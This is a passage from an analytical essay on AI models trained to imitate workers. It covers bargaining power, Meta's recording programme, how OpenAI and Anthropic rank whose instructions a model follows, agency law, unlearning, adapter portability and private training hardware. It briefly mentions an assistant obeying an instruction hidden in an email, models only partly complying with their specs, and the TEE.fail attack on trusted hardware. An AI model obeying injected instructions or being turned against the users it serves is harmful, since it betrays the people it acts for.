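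The analyst's work falls outside the favourable category. Wu and Sundararajan list financial modelling as easy to edit and hard to verify, and a credit memo is similar. She can fix a weak paragraph in a minute, but the bank may not learn for years whether she was right about the loan. By their reasoning, she should be reluctant to train a twin. Yet they also suggest that an investment banking analyst is likely to improve an AI system if the bank still needs her to vouch for its results. That is plausible, but it conflicts with their definition, because work that only an expert can vouch for is hard to verify.

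### Why the wage predictions differ

Pay falls in Cullen and colleagues' model when the employer owns the data, rises during training in Gans and Landry's, and can rise or fall in Wu and Sundararajan's. The results differ mainly because the two sides agree on pay at different times. In Cullen and colleagues' model, they bargain again after the AI has learned, when the firm needs the worker less. Gans and Landry set the wage at hiring, while the firm still needs her to teach the system. In Wu and Sundararajan's model, the worker trains her AI twin first, but the employer must still motivate her afterwards, so the effect on pay depends on how the twin changes her effort and the manager's ability to judge it.

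The models also differ on what happens when a worker withholds knowledge. In Cullen and colleagues' model, she produces less, so the firm loses output as well as training data. In Gans and Landry's, she can obstruct the training without doing worse work. This is closer to the behaviour that workers describe in the survey, because an unrecorded phone call can settle a difficult case just as effectively as an email.

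Gans and Landry note that one project could raise wages while the system learns and lower them later for the workers who remain. The analyst's six years of memos are already on the bank's servers, so the bank doesn't need her cooperation to use them. A law that gave her ownership of the memos would let her charge for them, though not much if thirty-nine colleagues have similar ones. She already has some bargaining power over the knowledge still in her head, without any new law. O'Connor expects workers with this kind of knowledge to have more power in the next few years than they might think.

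She loses some of that power each time she tells the model why she rejected a forecast, because her explanation adds a little of her knowledge to the bank's files. She should therefore agree on a price before the bank starts logging her corrections, and the agreement should cover her future pay as well as a fee for the data. If it covers only the fee, the bank could recover the money by holding down her pay at her next salary review.

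### Recording employees at Meta

In April 2026 Meta started recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screen activity to train its AI systems, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The company was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and according to Gans and Landry, many employees believed the recordings would train their replacements. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that agents built to use computers need real examples of people using them. Meta said it used the data for nothing else.

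More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional. In early June, Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to thirty minutes at a time or request an exemption. In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Meta paused the whole programme later in June after sensitive data became visible across the company. In mid-September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) still described the programme as suspended.

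The protests came before the concessions in early June and probably helped to win them. It's much less clear that they stopped the programme, since the exposed data gave Meta another reason to halt it. The petition is evidence of open protest, not of the quiet obstruction in Gans and Landry's model. Such obstruction would be difficult to see, even from inside the company.

Meta wanted examples of ordinary computer use, not a replica of any one employee, and most people open menus and fill in forms in much the same way. A single employee opting out would have made almost no difference to Meta. Cullen and colleagues expect individual ownership to be worth least, and collective action to matter most, in this situation. The thirty-minute pause would be more useful to the analyst than to a Meta employee. If she used it whenever she discussed a difficult borrower, the bank would record nearly all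 of her working day but miss most of the judgement it wanted to copy.

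## Whose instructions should come first when they conflict?

Paying the analyst well for her knowledge leaves open what the bank may later tell the model to do. Suppose the bank cuts her job and asks the model to help negotiate her severance pay. Or suppose that after she leaves, she gets access to the model and asks it for a former client's secrets. While she still works there, she and the bank might both want it to phone borrowers in her cloned voice without revealing that it is an AI, which the developer forbids. She might also ask it for a memo accepting a forecast that, judging by what it has learned about her, she would normally reject.

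In each case the model has to treat someone as its principal, the party an agent acts for and takes instructions from. A contract can name that party, but the laboratory has already trained the base model to put some people's instructions ahead of others'.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how its GPT models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the businesses that build on its models. Here the developer is the platform, which passes on the bank's settings. The user is whoever types the request, who could be the analyst, a colleague or a human resources manager.

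Every rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has one of five levels, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. OpenAI sets System rules for particular products or user ages, and customers can't change them. Businesses can change Developer rules, and users can lift User rules by explicitly asking. A Guideline doesn't apply when the context makes it obvious that it shouldn't. The October revision regrouped the rules around five values, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

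Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but the order isn't strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users without giving a reason, much as a manager can direct an employee, but it can't turn Claude against the users it is serving. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

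Both companies assign authority by a party's role in the conversation, and neither gives a role to the person the model imitates. Suppose the persona prompt states that the analyst distrusts optimistic forecasts. GPT would treat that sentence as an instruction from the business customer, the bank, which could delete it at any time. The analyst has authority only when she is typing to the model herself, and then only as a user, one step below the bank.

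The model should still show her some consideration. OpenAI wants GPT to take care over people who appear in its work or rely on the results. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. Neither company's guidance lets her give or cancel instructions. OpenAI also requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow. This used to be a Root rule but is now a User rule, so the permission presumably comes from the user and not from the person harmed. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although the answer Mowshowitz got from Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference.

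These rankings describe what the companies are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. When OpenAI tested older models, overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to keep a bank's secrets or protect the analyst.

### Severance and the duty of loyalty

Suppose the bank would pay up to $120,000 to settle quickly, and the analyst would accept $60,000 rather than fight. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle, at $90,000. But the model has six years of her messages, including some about her mortgage and many that show how she gives way in long arguments. If it estimates her limit well, the bank can open at $55,000 and settle at $65,000, which is $25,000 less than she might have received without the model.

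A manager at the bank can give the model thirty draft offers the night before and ask how she would react to each. This is probably more tempting than having the model write to her, and a rule that only stopped it from writing to her would not prevent this.

The rankings don't prevent the bank from using the model to negotiate a lower settlement with the analyst. The manager is the user, the bank is the business customer, and they want the same thing. A lower settlement is the purpose of the task, so OpenAI's rule on side effects doesn't apply. The analyst would be better protected if the bank negotiated with her in a chat window. She could then argue that she was a user, and that a bank running the model on Claude couldn't turn it against her. If the bank sent her the same words by email, she would be an outsider. It makes little sense for her protection to depend on whether the bank uses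 chat or email.

The law of human agents handles these conflicts better. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal in everything connected with the agency. The agent must not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party. An agent can serve two principals in a transaction between them, but must deal fairly and in good faith with both, tell each that it also acts for the other, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement.

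A principal can consent to conduct by an agent that would otherwise be disloyal. The consent counts only if the agent obtained it in good faith and disclosed the material facts. It must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause in the analyst's contract allowing the bank to use the model "for any business purpose" would be unlikely to count as consent to using it in severance negotiations, which aren't part of the ordinary course of writing credit memos. Full disclosure would mean telling her that the bank had asked the model for her lowest acceptable figure and what the model answered, which would leave the bank little to gain from asking.

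The comparison with a human assistant has limits, because the *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In law, the model is therefore the bank's tool and owes nobody loyalty. The analyst is also the bank's agent, and while employed she owes it loyalty in her work. But she assigned the model tasks, corrected its drafts and probably told it things she wouldn't have told her manager. If the model were a human assistant, she could reasonably claim to be one of its two principals, and the bank would need her informed consent before asking it to bargain against her.

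An accurate imitation would also be useless as the bank's negotiator, because the analyst wouldn't help the bank underpay her. The bank therefore wants to combine what the model has learned about her with someone else's aims. A law or contract that protects her only against false imitations wouldn't prevent this, because more accurate information about her can make the model more harmful to her.

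### The client's secrets

If the analyst asks for a former client's secrets, the model should follow the bank's instruction to keep borrowers' accounts confidential. As a former employee, she is no longer a user with a right to ask. Agency law supports this result, because an agent's duty not to use the principal's confidential information continues after the agency ends. She still owes that duty herself, so she can't avoid it by asking a model trained on her work.

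But the same principle protects her from the bank. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with a private lawsuit and learned a great deal about his finances. The state investment agency then hired the firm for an investigation that was likely to be against his interests. The House of Lords stopped KPMG from doing the work, holding that the duty of confidence continues after the engagement and the duty of loyalty have ended, and that the barriers KPMG had set up between its staff weren't good enough.

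The analyst could say the same of what she told the model about her health or her finances. OpenAI's new rules on memory help a little. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the Spec's example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant. GPT must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. It is less clear that the rules would protect a former user from an employer who asks for the information directly.

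Her request might also have a good purpose. Suppose she remembers that the bank hid a borrower's default from its regulator and wants the file as evidence. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The model still shouldn't send her the file, because it can't check her story. It could tell her about this legal protection, and the bank should have to preserve the records.

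### A model that answers to one person

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern Branwen, 2026) proposes replacing this kind of hierarchy with a guardian angel, a model that would emulate one user's personality, values and preferences and answer only to that user. The user would decide what is worth doing, and the model would direct other agents to do it.

Branwen argues that the companies selling chatbots profit from advertising and subscriptions, and in the longer run from replacing their users, because a person who has to review everything limits how much work an AI can do. Someone who relies on such a chatbot has the usual problem with agents, which is that its aims differ from their own. A model that has learned that person's values narrows the difference. If it captures them well enough, Branwen writes, "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself".

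When the model is unsure, it should ask, then train on the answer so it doesn't have to ask the same question again. The questions would be frequent at first and fall to a few hard ones a day. Branwen doesn't want them to reach zero, because a model that never asks is probably overconfident. Asking also avoids the need to work out what is good in general, although Branwen accepts this doesn't solve the larger problem of aligning AI.

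The proposal's possible security benefit should appeal to a bank. A general assistant may obey any instruction that reaches it, including one hidden in an email. Branwen thinks a model with a settled identity would treat such an instruction as a person treats a phishing message, but this is still speculation. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype, planned to train it on about a gigabyte of personal writing and chat logs, and had founded a start-up to build guardian angels.

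Branwen accepts that developers' rules may have a place in systems everyone uses, but objects to them inside a personal model. The model shouldn't steer its user in any direction the user didn't choose. It should also be able to be as rude or heretical as its user, because every edit made to protect the developer's reputation makes the imitation less accurate. In Branwen's words, "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem either", where GA stands for guardian angel.

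This argument is convincing about tone. Suppose the analyst would call a forecast a fantasy, but the laboratory's training makes the model call it "somewhat optimistic". A colleague who knows how bluntly she writes would conclude that she was only slightly worried. The softer wording protects nobody and could lead the bank to make a bad loan.

It is much less convincing about phoning borrowers. The analyst and the bank both approve of calls that don't disclose the synthetic voice, so a model perfectly loyal to either would make them. Only a limit that neither can waive, such as OpenAI's disclosure rule for synthetic speech, protects the borrowers.

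Limits of this kind also apply to human agents, who have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. A lawyer owes a client undivided loyalty but still can't help the client commit fraud. We also accept some risk from a person's bad intentions because one person has limited time to act on them. The case for limits on a model is stronger because it can phone a thousand borrowers in an afternoon.

OpenAI shares part of Branwen's worry. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, because they would then be judging morality on a very large scale. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which fixed limits to have. A limit is easiest to defend when it stops the model from harming someone outside the conversation, and hardest when it shapes what the user may think or write in private.

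However, a guardian angel would protect its user, who might not be the person copied. Branwen suggests that such a model could also emulate other people, or groups such as the US Congress. The manager handling the analyst's severance could have his own guardian angel, entirely loyal to him, that imitated her whenever he wanted to know how she would react. Her instructions would have no more authority over it than they have under OpenAI's ranking.

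### What she wants now and what the model has learned

In the forecast example, the analyst's request conflicts only with her own past behaviour. She has rejected this finance director's forecasts for years, but now asks for a memo that accepts one. He may have signed a contract that makes the sales certain, or she may want to go home because it's late.

OpenAI's Spec covers a similar case, in which a user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweet things on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec counts both ordering it straight away and flatly refusing as mistakes. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether she would like to wait before deciding. The analyst's model could likewise point out that she usually cuts his forecasts by a fifth, ask whether something has changed, and then write what she tells it to.

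The lava cake case is easier because the user explicitly asked for help with her impulses, whereas the model only inferred that the analyst distrusts the forecasts. KIberblick reports that under the Spec, preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. GPT should also keep what people told it separate from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a single request into a standing preference. This is difficult when a system stores both as lines in one persona file.

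After she leaves, the bank might want to rent her model to another lender. If it asks the model whether she would mind and the model answers that she wouldn't, the bank might treat that answer as her permission. Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the Spec that rejects this reasoning: GPT can help someone reflect on a choice, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made. The passage is about users, but it should apply at least as strongly to someone who isn't there to correct the prediction.

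### How accurate the imitations are

If imitations were nearly perfect, asking the model might be a reasonable substitute for asking the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues, is the largest relevant test. They built language-model twins of Americans from each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 studies whose plans they had registered in advance, they compared the twins' answers with the people's own on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

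The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the twins would correctly identify which of two randomly chosen participants gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The twins were also only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal data. They relied on stereotypes, varied too little from one another, showed ideological bias, represented some groups better than others, and behaved more rationally than the people they imitated.

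The models in the study date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. People also don't give exactly the same answers when asked twice, so no twin could reach a correlation of 1.

Survey answers are weak evidence about credit memos. The analyst has left hundreds of examples of her work, and the facts of a loan limit what a competent person can write about it. But those limits also make it easy to overestimate how well a model imitates her. Suppose every analyst at the bank would have made the same recommendation on 45 of 50 old loan files. A competent general model gets those right without knowing anything about her. If the personal version also matches her on two of the other five, the platform can advertise 94% agreement, although the model predicted her correctly in only 40% of the cases where her judgement was distinctive.

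The survey results are much more relevant to whether she would agree to a new use of her model. That question is about her attitudes, and she may never have faced it before, so her work data contains little evidence of how she would answer. The bank would be relying on the model's imitation of her where there is the least evidence that it is accurate.

Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, studies a different task, in which AI clones search for a good match on behalf of the people they represent. The people might be looking for a partner, a therapist or someone to hire. In the simplest version of this theoretical model, personality is a single number between −1 and 1, and the person searching is at 0. If she meets m people and chooses the closest, the expected distance between them is:

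d = 1/(m + 1)

On the platform, each clone is a person's true number plus a random error, so two clones can match exactly even when the people behind them differ. Suppose the combined error of two clones has a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the platform searches an unlimited number of clones, the best match will be about 0.16 away on average. The best match from meeting six people is closer, at an average distance of 1/7, or about 0.14.

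Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats the platform, and that two are enough when personality has enough dimensions. The clones' disadvantage is small in that case, because neither method finds a much closer match than picking someone at random. With 100 traits, a random person is on average 0.990 away, and the closer of two people is 0.985 away. The result also assumes that people judge a match perfectly when they meet, and that clones are wrong to some extent about every trait.

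The theorem doesn't imply that the analyst's model will write bad memos, because writing a memo isn't a search for a compatible personality. A memo may draw on only a few of her habits, and a colleague can check it. But a similar problem could arise if the bank generated 200 versions of a memo and kept the one her model rated highest. Some would score well because they were good, and others because the model had wrongly predicted what she would think. Beyond some point, generating more versions would mostly find memos that the model rated higher than she would.

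Branwen's remedy of asking the principal works in all these cases as long as she is available and willing to answer. Once she has left, the model's training can't reflect any later changes in her views, while the bank's loans and the economy keep changing. So the bank can reasonably use what the model learned to fill small gaps in its instructions, but it has less reason to do so each year.

### A possible order of authority

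The four conflicts suggest an order that differs from both companies' rankings mainly by giving the person copied a place in it:

| Priority | Who decides | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The law, and the developer through published limits that protect outsiders | Fraud, impersonation and undisclosed AI calls. Neither the bank nor the analyst can waive these |
| 2 | The person copied | A veto over use against her, over her name and voice, and over new uses after she leaves |
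| 3 | The bank | The work itself, confidentiality, and who may query the model |
| 4 | The user | Individual tasks, within the bank's limits |
| 5 | Nobody directly: the model relies on what it has learned about her | Gaps in everyone's instructions |

The analyst's veto stops the severance request, but it doesn't entitle her to the client's secrets, which the bank still controls. The model is honest with borrowers on the phone. It accepts the forecast in the memo if the analyst confirms that she means it and the bank's lending rules allow it. The developer's commercial terms, such as a ban on building competing products, stay in its contract and don't affect whose instructions come first.

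This order works only if the model has two duties. It should disclose whom it serves, to the analyst as well as to colleagues and borrowers. A notice above each answer could read: "This model works for the bank. It learned from her work up to March 2026, and she has not reviewed this answer." It should also refuse work against the person copied, including rehearsals she never sees. She could waive that protection for a particular occasion after full disclosure. For instance, she and the bank might agree to let the model propose a settlement, with both seeing every question and answer.

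The bank would object that "against her" could cover almost anything, since every memo the model writes after she leaves competes with her in a sense. The rule should therefore apply only where she is the other party, as in a negotiation, a disciplinary case or a lawsuit. If the bank suspects her of taking bribes, it can still search her loan files and work emails, but it can't ask the model whether she would take one, which would be poor evidence anyway. The bank would also dislike needing her consent for new uses when it paid for the model and has to answer for its mistakes. However, she can only refuse a use, not make the bank send a memo it thinks is wrong.

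The analyst might think her veto gives her too little, since it doesn't pay her or stop the model from doing her old job inside the bank if she agreed to that use. She would need a separate agreement for that, with a time limit and a price. Colleagues will also associate the model's opinions with her after she leaves. Removing her name is a better remedy than letting her direct the model's work, because then she would be directing the bank's lending without working there.

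Branwen would presumably reject the arrangement because the bank directs a model of someone else's mind. Branwen could also point out that developers tend to expand "limits that protect outsiders" to cover whatever embarrasses them. A short published list of the limits would help, especially if the developer had to name who each one protects.

The platform would worry about losing customers to a competitor that lets employers do as they like, which is a good reason to put the veto in legislation or a union contract. The platform also has to enforce the veto by putting it among the instructions that customers can't edit. Otherwise, the bank could delete it from its settings when it cuts her job.

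The laboratory objects on more technical grounds that its base model can't determine from a conversation whom a persona prompt describes, or whether that person has consented. If it accepted any user's claim to be the analyst, a fraudster or an annoyed colleague could shut down her model or approve a new use for it. The platform should therefore verify her identity when it builds the model and give her a separate account for exercising the veto, one that the bank can't close when it cancels her email address.

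## Which arrangements let people inspect, stop and withdraw the model?

The analyst's veto works only if the software enforces it. If the platform blocks severance rehearsals in the ordinary chat window but a manager can run the same adapter from a test account, her veto doesn't prevent them. Meaningful control is the practical ability to inspect the model, instruct it, refuse a use, stop it, move it and delete it. The analyst and the bank may each have some of these abilities and lack others, whatever the contract says about ownership.

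### What each test requires

To inspect the model, the analyst needs logs that record who asked each question, which files the model retrieved, which tools it used, what it answered, and which version of the adapter and persona prompt was running. She also needs to be able to put test questions to the model, because the adapter is a file of numbers and she would learn almost nothing by opening it.

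The people whose actions appear in the log shouldn't be able to edit it. Anthropic applies this rule to its approved reviewers, who can't suppress or modify the log that records each time they access customer data. Some organisations can also get audit logs of that access, so the bank might learn when a laboratory's staff had looked at its data. But those logs wouldn't show the analyst when her manager questioned her model. She shouldn't see borrowers' accounts after she leaves, so the platform could show her the user, the time and the stated purpose of each query, and leave out the loan.

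To instruct the model, she must be able to edit its settings, and the software must rank her instructions above those of anyone she wants to overrule.

Refusing a use is harder because the software has to recognise it. The platform could make each user pick a purpose from a list, then block any purpose she has refused. But a manager preparing for severance talks could pick "credit analysis", so someone independent would have to compare a sample of users' questions with their stated purposes.

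Stopping the model takes at least two steps. Revoking its access keys stops it from acting, but it will still answer anyone who queries it until the platform stops running it. Any copy on another server has to be shut down separately.

Moving the model requires exporting its adapter, memory store and persona prompt, and having a base model that works with the adapter. Deleting it requires finding and erasing every copy of those three parts. Inspection can also conflict with deletion, because the logs that let the analyst inspect the model contain its answers, which she may later want the bank to delete.

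### Deleting one person's contribution

A private adapter is the easiest case. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, describe a system from Microsoft AI that keeps everything it learns about a user in one folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes. The folder holds a small personal adapter, a record of which subjects the user tends to ask about, and steering vectors, which are numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity to change its style. Many users share the base model and a set of specialist adapters, but nothing about any user goes into them. In simplified form, the weights in use are:

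W′ = W + (w₁B₁A₁ + … + wₖBₖAₖ) + BᵤAᵤ

W is the base model, the terms in brackets are the specialist adapters with their mixing weights, and BᵤAᵤ is the user's own adapter. Deleting the folder removes BᵤAᵤ and the user's influence on the mixing weights. The shared files stay as they were before the user arrived.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether removing a user's folder removes the personalisation, using two small models and four invented users. They ran the system without the folder and compared the words it produced with those of a version that had never been personalised. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical. Two samples from the same model differ by about 0.15 by chance, so the researchers accepted anything up to about 0.30. With that limit, 82% of the comparisons passed on one model and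 89% on the other. With a limit of 0.15, fewer than a quarter would have passed on either model. The pass rate mostly reflects the limit they chose, so the real guarantee that the personalisation is gone is that the shared weights never changed. The software also runs this check just before it deletes the folder, so the check can't detect a backup.

A shared adapter has no separate folder for one analyst's work, because all forty analysts' memos adjust the same numbers. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model with the same statistical distribution as one trained without her data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. It should be feasible for one bank's adapter, which is small enough to retrain on the other thirty-nine analysts' memos. If a laboratory had put her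 memos into the base model, retraining would not be feasible.

To make an analyst's work easier to remove, the bank could train eight adapters on five analysts each and combine the adapters' answers. When an analyst left, it would only have to retrain one of the eight. But each adapter would learn from far fewer memos and might perform worse.

Methods that need less computing adjust the existing weights to weaken the influence of particular data. It is difficult to verify that they have removed knowledge rather than just suppressed it in the model's output. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, gives the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning without permission. Blocking it from reproducing the text may leave it able to solve the same broad classes of problems. Similarly, the analyst's model might no longer quote her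 memo on the shipyard but still cut the finance director's forecasts by a fifth. The deletion would then have failed if she wanted to remove her judgement.

Deleting one person's data can also affect another's privacy. In an example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Bob doesn't request deletion because he has checked that the model doesn't reveal his personal information. Other people do request deletion, and the updated model then reveals Bob's information. In another example, the members of a guild vote to request deletion together. This is a reason to have trustees or a union handle requests for a shared adapter, because they could retest it for everyone after each removal.

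### What survives deletion

The memory store must be handled separately, because what the model learns at work may never enter its weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* treats removing stored entries as a distinct operation that has to cover summaries as well as the original records. If the platform deletes an email but keeps a note saying that the analyst distrusts the finance director, the model will continue to use the note.

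*Memory Undone* (2026) points out that deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived data, and that most systems were built to accumulate information. Contracts allow some of this data to remain. Thinking Machines Lab agrees to return or destroy a customer's confidential information on request and to certify the destruction in writing, except for copies in ordinary network backups. Under its terms, the company "may" delete what remains when a departing customer's 30-day export period ends. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data that its reviewers can see, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

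Encryption helps with forgotten copies. If the platform encrypts every stored copy with one key, destroying that key makes all of them unreadable at once, including backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted or drafts the model has already written.

Those drafts may be enough to recreate the model after it is deleted. *GRAFT* (2026) summarises an existing method, Trans-LoRA, for transferring an adapter's abilities to a new adapter. The old model and its adapter generate synthetic examples from a few samples, a filter discards the poor ones, and the new adapter is trained on the rest. The bank could have the analyst's model generate 5,000 practice memos, delete the adapter as promised, and then train a replacement on those memos. It could also use her real memos, which it has to keep as loan records. A certificate of deletion covers only the old adapter,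 so she also needs a promise that nobody will train another model of her from the memos or the drafts, and records of the platform's training runs that an outsider can check.

### Moving to another base model

The Data Transfer Initiative's *future of AI portability* (2025) discusses what happens when people have used a service for so long that it is "smart about them". They may want to take what it has learned to another provider. Text is easy to take because the persona prompt and most of the memory store will work with almost any capable model, though the new model may interpret a phrase such as "sceptical of forecasts" a little differently.

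An adapter is much harder to move because it fits only the base model it was trained on. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert an adapter to a new base model without training data. The software finds the most important directions in the old and new base models' weights, aligns them, and projects the old adapter onto the new directions. This takes about twenty minutes on an ordinary graphics chip.

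Their results are only weak evidence that the method works. They tested it with four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In fourteen of the sixteen combinations, the converted adapter changed the new model's accuracy by less than 1%. Adapters trained directly on the new model often made little difference either, so an adapter that did nothing would have scored nearly as well. The questions covered science and common sense, so they didn't test whether one person's judgement survives the move.

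*GRAFT*, from November 2026, starts with the old adapter and trains it further on the new model. It assumes that the training data is available. For now, the safest way for the bank or the analyst to keep a model movable is to keep its training examples.

Anyone who depends on someone else's base model may need to switch at short notice. Windsurf, a coding-agent start-up, gave its users a fine-tuned Anthropic model by default, according to *AI Neutrality* (2026). Anthropic cut off its access when reports emerged that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it moved ChatGPT users off older models that some of them preferred. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose workflows broke and OpenAI's eventual retreat. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two new models worldwide, days after releasing them, because of an order from the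 Trump administration, according to a news item alongside Sherwood News' *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI*. In all three cases, even a customer who owned an adapter outright would have had no base model to run it on.

### Workshop Labs' private training system

The analyst could address this by running an open base model herself, but good open models are very large. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. She would have to rent a server, and whoever runs it could normally read her data.

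Workshop Labs, the company that Drago and Laine founded, built a system called Silo to get round this. It relied on trusted execution environments, which are areas of a computer that the hardware isolates while it processes data, together with proof of the code being run and keys that the customer holds. In outline, private training of this kind works as follows:

1. The server starts a trusted execution environment on its processor and graphics chips. The hardware encrypts or shields the data in use, so the server's own administrators can't simply read it.
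2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If someone has added a line that copies emails to another disk, the fingerprints won't match.
4. If they match, the customer's computer releases the key to the data over a connection that ends inside the protected area.
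5. The software decrypts the data there, trains the adapter, and encrypts the adapter under the customer's key before saving it.
6. Whenever the customer wants to use the model, her computer checks the software that answers questions in the same way and releases the key again.

Encrypting the saved adapter with a key the customer holds lets the customer stop the model and delete it. Once the customer withholds the key and the current session ends, the company storing the adapter can't use it. Destroying the key effectively deletes every encrypted copy.

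In 2024 Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested the hardware protection on Nvidia's H100 chips and found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and hardly at all with larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the processor and the graphics chip. Training a very large model can move much more data between chips than answering the queries they tested, so the slowdown may be different.

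The proof shows which code is running but not whether the code is good. Someone competent has to read it, and most customers will have to trust whoever does. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the secret keys that sign the proofs and could then forge proofs. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the data centre's owner has.

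Private processing also prevents the developer from monitoring for fraud, and that monitoring was one of the better arguments for keeping voice models on its servers. The design protects the customer. If the bank opens the account, the bank holds the key, and the system hides the bank's use of the analyst's model from outsiders, including the analyst.

A user who holds a key still depends on the company staying in business. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, took over Workshop Labs in April 2026, according to *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs*. Neither company seems to have explained publicly what happened to the models people had already trained, or whether those people could take their models elsewhere. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists Kimi K2 Thinking among the models Tinker supports, and Silo supported it too, so a user who had exported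 an adapter might have been able to use it on Tinker if the file formats matched. She would have lost privacy, though, because Tinker's January 2026 terms let the company monitor customers' content, including by manual review. The terms also let the company remove a model or end a customer's access at any time without notice.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its own open-weight model, Inkling. It isn't the strongest available, but according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is betting that businesses care less about having the smartest model than about having one they can make their own. The customer in that plan is the analyst's employer, whereas Drago and Laine had set out to build models for people in her position.

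Other services have told customers in advance when they would close. BillinghamJ's *Humanloop acquired, sunsetting Sept 8th* reports that in the summer of 2025 Humanloop, a platform for building applications on language models, emailed customers that it was about to be acquired and would close on 8 September. After that date, neither the website nor the connection that customers' software used would work.

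### Greenblatt's proposals

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more general remedy in May 2025. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* responds to the worry, shared by Drago and Laine, that people will lose power once nobody needs their labour. Greenblatt offers it as quick guesses, written in about an hour and a half, but two of its ideas bear directly on control of a personal model.

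The first is mandatory interoperability. Regulation or a strong norm would make AI companies give outsiders all the access they need to customise a model and align it differently. Besides writing prompts, outsiders could train the full weights, define their own measure of error for each word, and attach probes that read the model's internal activity. Inspectors would check that the companies provided this access. Alternatively, the companies would hand their weights to several secure third parties, which would provide it instead. Greenblatt compares this with rules that separate a utility's network from the services sold over it. Some layer would still have to block uses such as bioweapons, but the companies couldn't use their terms of service to keep substantial control, or would at least have to make their rules for banning users transparent.

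Having several hosts hold the same base model would help the analyst or the bank to instruct a model and to move it. With three hosts, an adapter could keep working if any one of them closed, and Windsurf could have carried on with another. This arrangement wouldn't log how the bank used the model or delete anything, and the laboratory could still retire the base model unless the rules required the hosts to keep it available.

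Greenblatt's other proposal is to give every person an AI representative that advises them, acts for them, and warns them when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards. Greenblatt thinks most of the problem would go away if people had good representatives early enough. In a reply, Laine welcomed both ideas and said that aligning a model to one person would probably take training, not just prompts. Another commenter doubted that most people have more useful personal data than would fit in a prompt. If so, portability becomes a smaller problem, because a prompt is just text that can be given to any model. Greenblatt also doubts that local data matters much, whereas Drago and Laine hope it will keep people economically valuable.

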